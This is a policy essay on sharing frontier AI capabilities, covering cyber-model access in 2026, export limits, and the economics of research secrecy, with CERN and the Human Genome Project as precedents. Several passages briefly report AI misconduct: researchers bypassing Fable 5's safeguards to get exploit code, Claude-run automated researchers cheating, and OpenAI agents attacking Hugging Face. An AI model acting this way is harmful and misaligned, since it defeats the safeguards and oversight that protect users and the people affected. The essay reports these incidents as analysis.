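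### Who got the strongest cyber models in 2026

Companies have already had to decide who should get a dual-use model first. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders to repair them and attackers to exploit them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, including Microsoft, Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair widely used software first. It had no plans for a general release.

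On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. The new group included companies in power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages three months later. Organisations in its Daybreak programme were due to get the model a few days before paying users and developers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got access to Astra's full hacking abilities. The group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI planned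 to extend advanced cyber work to more defenders later through a scheme called Daybreak Blue.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who was to get it | Who decided | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Anthropic | They build or maintain critical software |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Anthropic, after working with partners and the US government | A successful attack on them could be catastrophic |
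| 26 June | Mythos 5 | A set of US organisations | US government | It considered them trusted partners |
| September | Astra with full cyber abilities | A small group of testers, mostly unnamed | OpenAI | They protect critical infrastructure |
| October | Mythos 5.1 and other models | Security professionals, in three tiers | Anthropic | They qualify through its verification programme |

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Their choices so far are easy to defend as efficient. If the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people in countries with no Glasswing partner. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* reports that the company has since added $35 million in credits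 for organisations that help volunteers secure open-source software.

However, a test based on the number of people affected favours large organisations. Fewer than 20 countries have 100 million inhabitants, so the water company or tax office of a small state would rarely pass it, even if an attack could bring the whole country to a halt. Repairing Linux also does not fix flaws in software written for a single ministry. A public body could reserve places for such users, but it would have to check their security just as carefully, because a poorly protected ministry could leak its access to attackers.

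### American limits on foreign users

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold both from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) called the order unprecedented for American AI models. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) reported that it also applied to many Anthropic employees.

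Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

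The government cited national security but, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details. Anthropic traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer known for open-weight models.

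Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders can test its claim about other models. If the claim is right, the order did little to keep this ability away from foreigners. The government could reply that it couldn't know at the time whether the same method would unlock something worse. Before the models returned, Anthropic added a filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also rejected more harmless requests.

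Almost all of an international distributor's users would count as foreign nationals under such an order. The distributor could have signed a contract, paid in advance and vetted every clinic, and still have lost the service on a Friday evening. A longer contract with Anthropic wouldn't have helped, because Anthropic was obeying the law.

Companies also set their own limits. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving organisations majority-owned by entities in China and other countries it considered adversarial, even if the organisations operated elsewhere. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reported that this might cost the company sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments could force such customers to share data or help state intelligence services. A research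 body open to every state could therefore be unable to offer all its members the same model.

### A reserve against being cut off

The nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), another precedent that Ho and colleagues mention, protects countries against this kind of interruption. A country that can't enrich uranium has to buy its reactor fuel abroad, and it may build an enrichment plant if it fears that suppliers will cut it off for political reasons. The bank gives it less reason to build such a plant, which could also produce material for weapons.

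The IAEA keeps up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, roughly enough to fill the core of one large reactor. Donors provided about $150 million, and the uranium arrived in 2019. A state may buy some only if it meets conditions that the IAEA's board set in advance:

- exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply, and it can't get fuel on the market or from another government;
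- the IAEA has found no diversion of declared nuclear material, and its board is not considering any problem with the state's safeguards;
- the state has an agreement in force that lets the IAEA apply safeguards to all its peaceful nuclear activities.

A buyer from the IAEA's uranium bank pays the market price, and the IAEA uses the money to replenish the stock. The buyer must also agree not to enrich the uranium further or pass it on without permission. The bank doesn't compete with ordinary suppliers, and its conditions leave little room for political decisions during a crisis.

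An AI reserve would be a capable model and enough computing capacity to run it. Member states would agree on safety rules beforehand, and the body would open the reserve to any member that followed them but lost its supplier for reasons beyond its control. Hospitals that used Fable 5 in June 2026 would have been obvious candidates for access.

The comparison with uranium is limited because uranium remains usable for decades, while the body would have to replace its model every few months to keep it close to the frontier. Nobody can reliably count the copies of a model's weights the way inspectors can weigh uranium, either. The body should therefore run the model on its own computers and give members access through an API, so that it could cut off any member that broke the rules.

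The body would need a model that no single government could withdraw. Moving a closed American model to a data centre in Geneva might not be enough, because the owner could still need a licence from the US government. With an open-weight model, the body could download the weights before a crisis and keep using them whatever the developer or its government later decided.

### When open models are only months behind

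AISI compared the hacking abilities of leading open-weight and closed models and found the open ones four to seven months behind. If four months is typical, most public services gain very little by paying for closed models. A ministry might spend a year on procurement, training and connecting its records, and by then it could download an open model better than the best closed model available when it began. But AISI measured only hacking, and the gap could be wider in other areas, such as medical advice in Hausa.

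Members would still need help, because a model is expensive to run even when its weights are free. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte of memory, so just holding it requires at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. One clinic would leave those chips idle most of the time, but hundreds of clinics could share them. A public distributor could run the model for all of them, adapt it to their languages, and publish its tests so that other countries don't have to repeat them.

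Hosted access to open-weight models would also be one of the safer things to distribute. A criminal can already download the same weights, so a hosted copy with filters and user accounts adds little danger. The danger comes from the original release, which the distributor does not control. The UN panel warns that the difference in safety between open and closed models will matter more as open models gain abilities that could threaten national infrastructure. If developers or their governments responded by ending open releases, members could keep the models they had but would fall further behind every month.

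Cyber defence is the main exception, because four months can determine whether defenders repair a flaw before attackers have a model that finds it. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. Project Glasswing took eight weeks to announce its second group of partners, which is almost half of a four-month head start. By then Anthropic had chosen about 200 organisations, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools.

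In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might be the ideal place for this work in the medium term. Such a body could publish its admission criteria, vet applicants before a model was ready, and give small countries' essential services a place in the queue for access. It would depend on developers to supply the models and on the US government to let foreigners use American ones.

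## Why companies keep frontier work private

A research body would depend on what AI companies choose to share. Companies publish a good deal when it benefits them, and they hold back much of the rest for simple economic reasons.

### Profit and credit

A company may spend millions of dollars on experiments before it finds a better way to train a model, but a rival can use the same method after reading a few pages about it. The company therefore earns extra money from the method only while its rivals don't have it.

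Selling the knowledge is difficult too. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in a 1962 essay that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (Dasgupta and David, 1987) credits this essay with laying the foundations of the modern economics of research and development. Patents solve part of the problem by giving inventors temporary exclusive rights to their inventions in return for publishing them. But AI companies train their models on private computers, so the owner of a patented training method would struggle to prove that a rival had used it.

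Academic scientists earn credit by publishing first, so they have good reason to disclose results quickly. Dasgupta and David (1994) examined this reputation-based reward system in *Toward a new economics of science*. The system works only if somebody else pays for the research, because a scientist who gives a discovery away can't also charge for it. In earlier work, they concluded that open science would always need public subsidies.

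Society gains when scientists disclose their research because others can check and build on it. *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”* (David, 2003) argues that rapid disclosure lets other researchers discard unreliable findings and combine the confirmed ones with what they already know. A company that keeps a method secret loses both this outside scrutiny and credit for the method.

### A disclosure decision

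Publishing research can cost a company money. In a hypothetical case, a developer finds a training method that earns it an extra $10 million a month until its rivals have it too. The rivals would need 12 months to find the method themselves, but only three months to start using it if the developer published it. Publishing would therefore cost the developer nine months of extra income, or $90 million.

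Publishing at once would also bring benefits worth $60 million: $30 million from attracting better researchers, $10 million from a stronger reputation, and $20 million from improvements that outsiders make to the method. If the company waits six months before publishing, these benefits fall to $45 million because the result is less novel. The total value of each option is

monthly profit × months of lead + benefits of publishing

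| Option | Months of lead | Profit from the lead | Benefits of publishing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 3 | $30 million | $60 million | $90 million |
| Publish after six months | 9 | $90 million | $45 million | $135 million |
| Keep the method secret | 12 | $120 million | None | $120 million |

The company does best by waiting six months, since it keeps most of its lead and most of the credit. Other assumptions give different answers, and the next table shows the totals, in millions of dollars, when one assumption changes at a time.

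| Change to the example | Publish at once | Publish after six months | Keep secret | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals find the method themselves in 4 months | 90 | 85 | 40 | Publish at once |
| The method earns only $2 million a month | 66 | 63 | 24 | Publish at once |
| Publishing brings half the benefits | 60 | 112.5 | 120 | Keep secret |
| Rivals would need 24 months to find the method | 90 | 135 | 240 | Keep secret |

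Competition for staff affects two of these assumptions. Researchers who change employers take what they know with them, so secrets don't last as long, and a company that lets its researchers publish may find it easier to hire good ones. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that Noam Shazeer was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI, although Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his company's team. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work at DeepMind, announced that he was going to Anthropic. Both effects make publishing more attractive. If companies are publishing less anyway, the most likely reason is that a technical lead now earns them more.

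The totals leave out everyone else's gains. Even if rivals and their customers would gain $200 million from having the method sooner, the company would receive none of it and would still delay publication.

### Methods and training data

Companies can withhold the methods and data behind a model, its weights, findings about its safety, and the existence or abilities of unreleased models. Many share some of these and withhold others.

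The most systematic evidence on methods comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which used 100 yes-or-no indicators to score how much 13 companies disclosed about their flagship models. Of these indicators, 34 covered the resources and methods that went into a model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, from public information. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The companies could then contest their scores.

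The average score was just under 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about how they had built their models, averaging 9.2 points out of 34. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of those points.

| Topic | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Size, languages and other properties of the training data | 15% |
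| Computing power, energy and environmental effects | 26% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 37% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Release and updates | 69% |

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. However, only nine indicators stayed the same between the last two editions, and the team deliberately made several others stricter. The set of companies also changed, and only half as many submitted their own reports. The 17-point fall therefore exaggerates any change in behaviour. But some companies did stop disclosing information they had previously made public. AI21 Labs, for instance, gave figures for its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

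Wan and colleagues suggest that companies treat their computing resources as a competitive advantage. They attribute secrecy about training data partly to copyright lawsuits. Anthropic settled one such lawsuit for $1.5 billion, so publishing a list of data sources could cost a developer far more than it would gain from researchers' goodwill.

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose almost everything on the list and stay in business. IBM may have had less to lose than the leading developers, since it put the total cost of one of its models at only about $10 million. It is also one of the four companies scored that sell mainly to other businesses. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, those four earned about five times as many points for disclosing how they built their models as the other nine, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before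 they buy.

### Tighter rules at Google DeepMind

In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the model design on which OpenAI later built ChatGPT. Google had given its rivals one of the most valuable ideas in the industry. By 2025 its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had become much more cautious about publishing.

Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting of research papers to the *Financial Times*, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper's report that "strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo and that authors often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for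 general use now."

ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind could not publish some papers at all, including those with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models. According to Berkowitz's *Shifting tides Google DeepMind reportedly slows research publications to sharpen competitive edge*, the company replied that it told researchers early on, through its rules, which work they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. Both accounts could be true, because a laboratory can publish hundreds of papers while holding back the few its competitors most want to read.

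DeepMind has also shared some of its most important work freely. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has reached more than two million researchers in 190 countries, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Sharing it brought DeepMind great prestige and Jumper a Nobel Prize, and did little to help competitors build a better chatbot.

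DeepMind may do less research of this kind in future. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* cites a July 2026 *Financial Times* analysis that found Google had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors within a year. In Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), a Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting to the company's Californian headquarters and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

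### Open weights with private methods

Open-weight models are the clearest sign that commercial developers don't keep everything private. They trail the best closed models by an average of about four months on a general index of capabilities, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). That is close to the lag that Britain's AISI measured for hacking.

A company that is a few months behind the leaders earns little by keeping its weights secret, because customers can buy a better model elsewhere. Releasing the weights may attract developers who will build on the model and perhaps pay for related services. The company might stop releasing weights if it took the lead.

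Open weights also reveal little about how the developer made the model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, requires open-source AI to come with a full data recipe. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included one. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released weights but averaged 30 points in the transparency index, well below the average for all companies.

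Mistral's position is also mixed. When it announced its partnership with CERN in October 2026, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, criticised companies that keep their advantages to themselves, CNA reported. But Mistral earned none of the 34 points for disclosing how it built its 2025 flagship model. It later released the weights of Mistral Medium 3.5 under a licence with an exception based on users' revenue, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026).

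Some publicly backed developers share much more. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. In September 2026, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released six models with their weights, code, training data and methods, according to WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026). The university says its largest model, with 375 billion weights, is designed to compete with leading open-weight systems. These releases show that developers without a commercial lead to protect can share their methods, but not that they would still do so at the frontier.

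### Safety findings

A safety finding often has little value as a trade secret. Suppose a company learns that its model gives dangerous medical advice in one language. Its rivals can't earn much from this information, so the company gains almost no competitive advantage by keeping it from them. But publication could frighten customers or help someone sue, so the company may still be better off keeping the finding private.

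The transparency index fits this explanation. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models could do, but only four evaluated risks before release and reported the results at launch. Only three published evidence that their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, while reporting a risk may increase the developer's legal liability.

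Google released a public preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before it published the model card, a six-page summary of the model's properties and tests. A late report is still useful to researchers, but people had already been using the model without it. British lawmakers complained that the card lacked any substantive detail about outside evaluations, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google DeepMind defended its conduct.

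According to Sherwood News's account of a *Financial Times* report on DeepMind, researchers also said the company had held back work that showed weaker performance by Google's own models, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. A public research body would want both kinds of result, but it has no way to count unpublished papers.

Companies do publish findings that embarrass them. Anthropic staff co-wrote the study in which automated researchers running on Claude sometimes cheated, and leading developers publish system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI also published a technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident quiet. The report is good evidence that a company will explain an incident others have noticed, but much weaker evidence that it would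 reveal one nobody else knew about.

### The 722 manuscripts

Developers often announce what a model can do without releasing it. In July 2025 OpenAI said that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The company did not explain the model's design or the cost per problem, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Google had also announced mathematical advances, including one from an unreleased research model.

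The largest such announcement came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had neither released nor named. They covered 372 families of results, and each family could include several proofs or consequences of one discovery. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. If each family answered one problem, about 9 per cent of the problems led to a published result.

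OpenAI shared more in its October release than it had for earlier results. In August it had published solutions to ten old problems, and the programmer Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many others the model had failed to solve. In September it claimed to have solved more than 100 open problems but did not name them. In October it gave the number of attempts and the average amount of computing per result, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that the release included shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families.

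An independent advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute used to produce mathematical results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing time for individual problems.

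Mathematicians can check a proof without access to whatever produced it. By the next day they had reason to be careful, because OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and had revised 14 others. About 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Such a check doesn't show whether a result is new or important.

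Outsiders can't check OpenAI's account of the model in the same way. The company said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI released the model and others could replicate the results. A research body trying to judge how fast AI is advancing would need to know what the model can do unaided, which it can't learn from the proofs alone.

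In February, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by leading mathematicians, and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Because outsiders chose the problems, the company could not pick a set on which its model happened to do well. A research body could organise such tests even without access to the model.

### How far the security argument reaches

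Companies also say that some secrecy prevents misuse. This is sometimes true, but a company protecting its profits can give the same reason. One test is whether the company shares the information with people who pose little risk. OpenAI offers its GPT-6 Cyber model only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In testing, the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, so there is an obvious reason to vet users. A company that withholds something even from vetted researchers who accept strict security rules probably has another motive.

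The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights, because their release can't be undone. The argument is strong for a model that can find flaws in widely used software, but weak for one that is no more dangerous than models already available to download. It also stops applying once open models catch up, which tends to happen within months.

The security case for secrecy is stronger for some information than for others. A technique that makes hacking agents much more effective could help a hostile state with enough chips, and the developer may be right to delay publishing it. It is hard to see how an attacker would use the cost of a training run, its energy use or the mix of languages in the data. Even details about security can be less sensitive than they sound. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies had disclosed how they protected their weights from theft, including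 Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

Security usually justifies delaying the publication of safety findings. Developers need time to respond to a new attack before anyone publishes the details. In the meantime, they can tell users that a safeguard is unreliable without explaining how to defeat it. Preventing misuse does not justify suppressing a paper that shows one model performs worse than another.

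Silence about an unreleased model's abilities is harder to defend. News that a model can find serious flaws in every major browser may encourage attackers to try something similar, but it gives them little practical help, and it warns defenders to prepare. Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do while restricting access to it. If even an announcement would be dangerous, a company can tell governments in confidence. The risk of helping attackers is almost no reason to keep secret the prompts used to produce a mathematical proof, especially when nobody outside the company can use the model.

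### What public ownership would remove

A publicly owned laboratory could do without the revenue from keeping its methods exclusive, as long as governments paid for its research. In the invented example, a method that earns its owner nothing is worth $60 million if the laboratory publishes it at once, $45 million if it waits six months and nothing if it keeps the method secret, so publishing at once is the best choice.

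An international laboratory would also have a commercial reason to keep its work private if it had to earn its own money. Under the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues proposed, member states could own or license valuable inventions, which would give them something to lose by publishing. Private partners may also want exclusive use of what they help fund. EFAI, the new European laboratory, relies partly on private money and has not settled its licences, so its public ownership doesn't yet guarantee that outsiders can use its results.

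Governments have their own reasons for secrecy. If member states believe that a method gives their armed forces or intelligence services an advantage worth $10 million a month, the totals are the same as for the company, and the laboratory does best to delay publication. They may value the advantage much more and keep the method secret permanently. Joint ownership by several countries wouldn't necessarily help, because they might agree to share the method only with each other.

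Rivalry between institutions would also remain. Credit for publishing first encourages scientists to announce finished results, but also to hide their data and half-finished ideas until then. A director who needs governments to renew the budget may be as reluctant as any company to publicise a failed project. A laboratory could reduce these problems by setting deadlines for releasing data and by publishing failed experiments.

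Chatham House points out that even a publicly owned laboratory would rely on data and engineering knowledge that companies want to keep private. It also warns that researchers may find such a laboratory less attractive if they have to work behind the frontier.

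## What CERN and the Human Genome Project show

CERN has had public funding and a duty to publish since 1954, so its history shows how a laboratory operates when it doesn't have to earn money from its discoveries. The Human Genome Project is a closer test of the economics, because a private company sequenced the same genome at the same time and restricted its data. An economist later compared what happened to genes under each set of rules.

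### CERN's founding rules

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the laboratory to "pure scientific and fundamental" research, mainly on high-energy particles. CERN must have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, similarly promises to work only for peaceful purposes, according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025).

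The duty to publish applies to CERN, not to the governments that fund it. They must help scientists exchange information, but each may withhold anything whose release it considers against its security interests.

Each member state has one vote on CERN's Council, whatever its size. Most decisions need a simple majority, the budget needs two-thirds of the members voting, and admitting a new member needs the agreement of all members. CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government.

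CERN's members pay in proportion to their average national income over three years. The Council can cap any one state's share and make allowances for poorer members. If three states ran a laboratory and one state's share were capped, for example, the other two could make up the difference in proportion to their incomes.

| Invented member | National income | Contribution without a cap | Contribution with a 50% cap | Votes |
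|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large state | 600 billion | 600 million | 500 million | 1 |
| Medium state | 300 billion | 300 million | 375 million | 1 |
| Small state | 100 billion | 100 million | 125 million | 1 |

The medium and small states could pass a budget against the wishes of the large state, even though it pays at least half the bill. The large state's main protection is that it can leave. A member that gives notice can usually withdraw at the end of the following financial year, which makes the threat credible but gives the laboratory time to adjust.

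States that join CERN late must contribute to the cost of what the others have already built, and this money reduces the other members' payments. A government therefore saves little by waiting until a project has succeeded. If it never joins, it can still read the published results, but CERN favours companies in its member states when it awards contracts.

These rules make it hard for one government to control CERN, but politics still affects its decisions. Chatham House notes that the Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

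### Inventions and licences

The magnets, detectors and software that physicists need to find a Higgs boson can have other uses, even though the particle itself cannot be sold. CERN has filed patents since 1988 to help spread such technologies to European industry.

CERN's *Policy on the Management of Intellectual Property in Knowledge Transfer Activities* (2020) prioritises spreading technology over earning money from it. CERN normally keeps ownership of the technologies its scientific programme produces, favours open-source licences for its software, and does not transfer technology for military use.

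Even so, staff should report an invention to CERN's technology-transfer experts before making it public, because publishing it can make it impossible to patent. The experts tell the inventor within four weeks whether CERN will seek a patent. If it might, anyone who discusses the invention with CERN in the meantime needs to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

CERN will also consider giving a company an exclusive licence if the company must invest heavily before it can sell a product, or if it paid for all the research itself. The licence stays exclusive only if the company exploits the technology, and CERN can still use the technology freely in its own research.

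The team that developed a technology normally gets a third of the net revenue, up to 100,000 Swiss francs a year, and its department gets another third, up to 200,000. The rest goes to a fund for further technology transfer. If an invention earned 900,000 francs net in a year, the team would get 100,000, the department 200,000 and the fund 600,000. All of this money goes into operating budgets.

The ban on military transfers is hard to combine with open source. CERN's policy defines open source by the principles of the Open Source Initiative, which don't allow a licence to exclude a field of use, so an army can download CERN's open-source software. This matters little for a program that reconstructs the paths of particles, but an AI laboratory that adopted both rules would have to choose between them when it built a model with military uses.

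### The release of the World Wide Web

CERN gave away the World Wide Web long before it wrote this policy. Tim Berners-Lee, a British computer scientist on its staff, proposed the Web in 1989 to help physicists find and share information. On 30 April 1993, CERN put the Web's basic browser, server and library of common code in the public domain. According to CERN Courier, the decision was deliberate.

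Two of CERN's directors, Walter Hoogland and Helmut Weber, signed a memo giving up all of CERN's intellectual property rights in the World Wide Web code and allowing anyone to "use, duplicate, modify and redistribute it". CERN released the next version in 1994 under an open-source licence. It kept the copyright to that version so it could attach conditions, which it could not do with the code it had given up.

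By late 1993 there were more than 500 known web servers, and the Web accounted for 1 per cent of internet traffic. CERN says the release had an immediate effect on the Web's spread, but these figures don't show how fast the Web would have grown without it. Gopher, a rival system developed at the University of Minnesota, offers a rough comparison. Earlier in 1993 the university announced that it would charge some users for the server software, and many developers moved to the Web. But that same year the Web also gained Mosaic, an easily installed browser that showed pictures alongside text. Free software probably helped the Web to win, but nobody can say how much.

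CERN's release of the Web shows that a public laboratory can give away something worth a fortune, but not that it would do so knowingly. CERN had no plans to sell software, and few people in 1993 had any idea what the Web would be worth. The developers of a frontier model, and the governments that paid for it, would have a much better idea of its value.

### ITER's shared parts and shared know-how

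*The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion article in Science|Business, argues that CERN owes much of its success to its binding treaty, which provided a framework for decades of growth. The fusion project ITER also has a binding treaty but has had much more trouble.

China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building ITER, an experimental reactor in southern France, to test whether nuclear fusion could produce useful energy. Fusion could become a large industry, so each member wants its own companies to learn how to build the parts. The members contribute mostly components rather than money, and they share the resulting know-how.

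ITER must publish its scientific results, but only after a reasonable period for obtaining legal protection, usually a patent. This is more cautious than CERN's Convention, as one would expect where the results may have commercial value. ITER's rules on information and intellectual property must also treat all members equally.

Dividing the work this way makes the reactor harder to build. Europe is making five of the vacuum vessel's nine steel sectors, and South Korea made the other four. In 2022 ITER announced that the edges of completed sectors deviated too far from the design to be welded as planned, and the repairs took years. ITER's director-general can't simply switch to another supplier, because each member's government is responsible for its own components.

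ITER originally planned to start its reactor in 2016 and build it for about €5 billion. In 2024 it proposed to begin research operations in 2034 and estimated that the cost would rise by another €5 billion, after earlier increases had taken most estimates above €20 billion. The exact total is unknown, because members pay their own manufacturers and don't have to report the prices. Fusion is hard and the reactor is the first of its size, so the division of work can't account for all of the delay.

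An AI laboratory could avoid most of these problems by collecting contributions in money, as CERN mainly does, and buying standard chips. If members insisted on supplying their own chips, data centres and software, the laboratory's engineers would have to make the equipment and software work together, and the chips might be out of date before they succeeded.

### The Bermuda Principles and Celera

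The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as an American government programme, with a plan to spend $3 billion over 15 years on reading the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. About 20 centres in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China eventually shared the work, without a treaty or central laboratory like CERN's. They could divide the work because each centre could sequence a piece of a chromosome without waiting for the others.

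The centres had reasons to hold on to their data, since the first team to find a disease gene could publish the discovery and perhaps patent it. American rules from 1992 let grant-holders keep their data private for up to six months. In February 1996, leaders of the public effort met in Bermuda and agreed on much stricter rules, which became known as the Bermuda Principles. The centres would release any assembled stretch of more than about 1,000 letters, preferably within 24 hours, and would send finished sequences to public databases immediately.

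Funders backed the rule by making rapid release a condition of their grants. Rapid release also helped the centres to coordinate, because each could see what the others had done. But scientists who released data at once risked losing the credit if someone else analysed it first. Participants at a 2003 meeting in Fort Lauderdale therefore asked users of a large dataset to let its producers publish the first overall analysis, which kept the data open and gave the producers a better chance of credit.

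In May 1998 Craig Venter, a biologist formerly at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced a private rival to the public project, which became the company Celera. It planned to sequence the genome in three years for about $300 million, a tenth of the public budget. Celera broke the whole genome into small fragments, sequenced them and used computers to put them back in order. It also used the public project's data, which it could download every day for free, but required others to sign a contract to use its own.

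When Celera published its draft genome in 2001, academic researchers could view the data for free but not redistribute it, and companies had to negotiate a licence to use it commercially. The public project kept sequencing and released the remaining genes by 2003, after which anyone could use the public version instead. Celera's restrictions on any one gene therefore lasted about two years at most.

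### What Celera's restrictions cost

The economist Heidi Williams used this episode to measure how restrictions on information affect later research. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), she identified 1,682 genes that Celera had sequenced by 2001 but the public project had not. She compared them with genes the public project had released, which were free to everyone from the start.

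Williams measured how many scientific papers had linked each gene to a human trait or disease by 2009, whether scientists had established any such link, and whether a diagnostic test based on the gene was available. The restrictions reduced research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent. The Celera genes still lagged years after the restrictions ended, perhaps because researchers had built their early work around other genes and stayed with them.

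The two groups of genes may have differed from the start. If the public centres had sequenced the most medically promising genes first, Celera would have been left with less promising ones, which researchers would have studied less under any rules. Williams therefore took account of a gene's location and of how much scientists had studied it before anyone sequenced it. She also followed the same genes over time and found that research on the Celera genes increased, relative to others, after they entered the public domain, a change that inherent differences between the genes can't explain.

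Williams's results are strong evidence that restricting access to existing information can reduce later research on it. Her study does not establish that the world would have been better off without Celera, because it compares what happened with a world in which the same genes had been public all along. It also does not show how much research was lost altogether, because a scientist who avoided a Celera gene may have made an equally useful discovery about another one.

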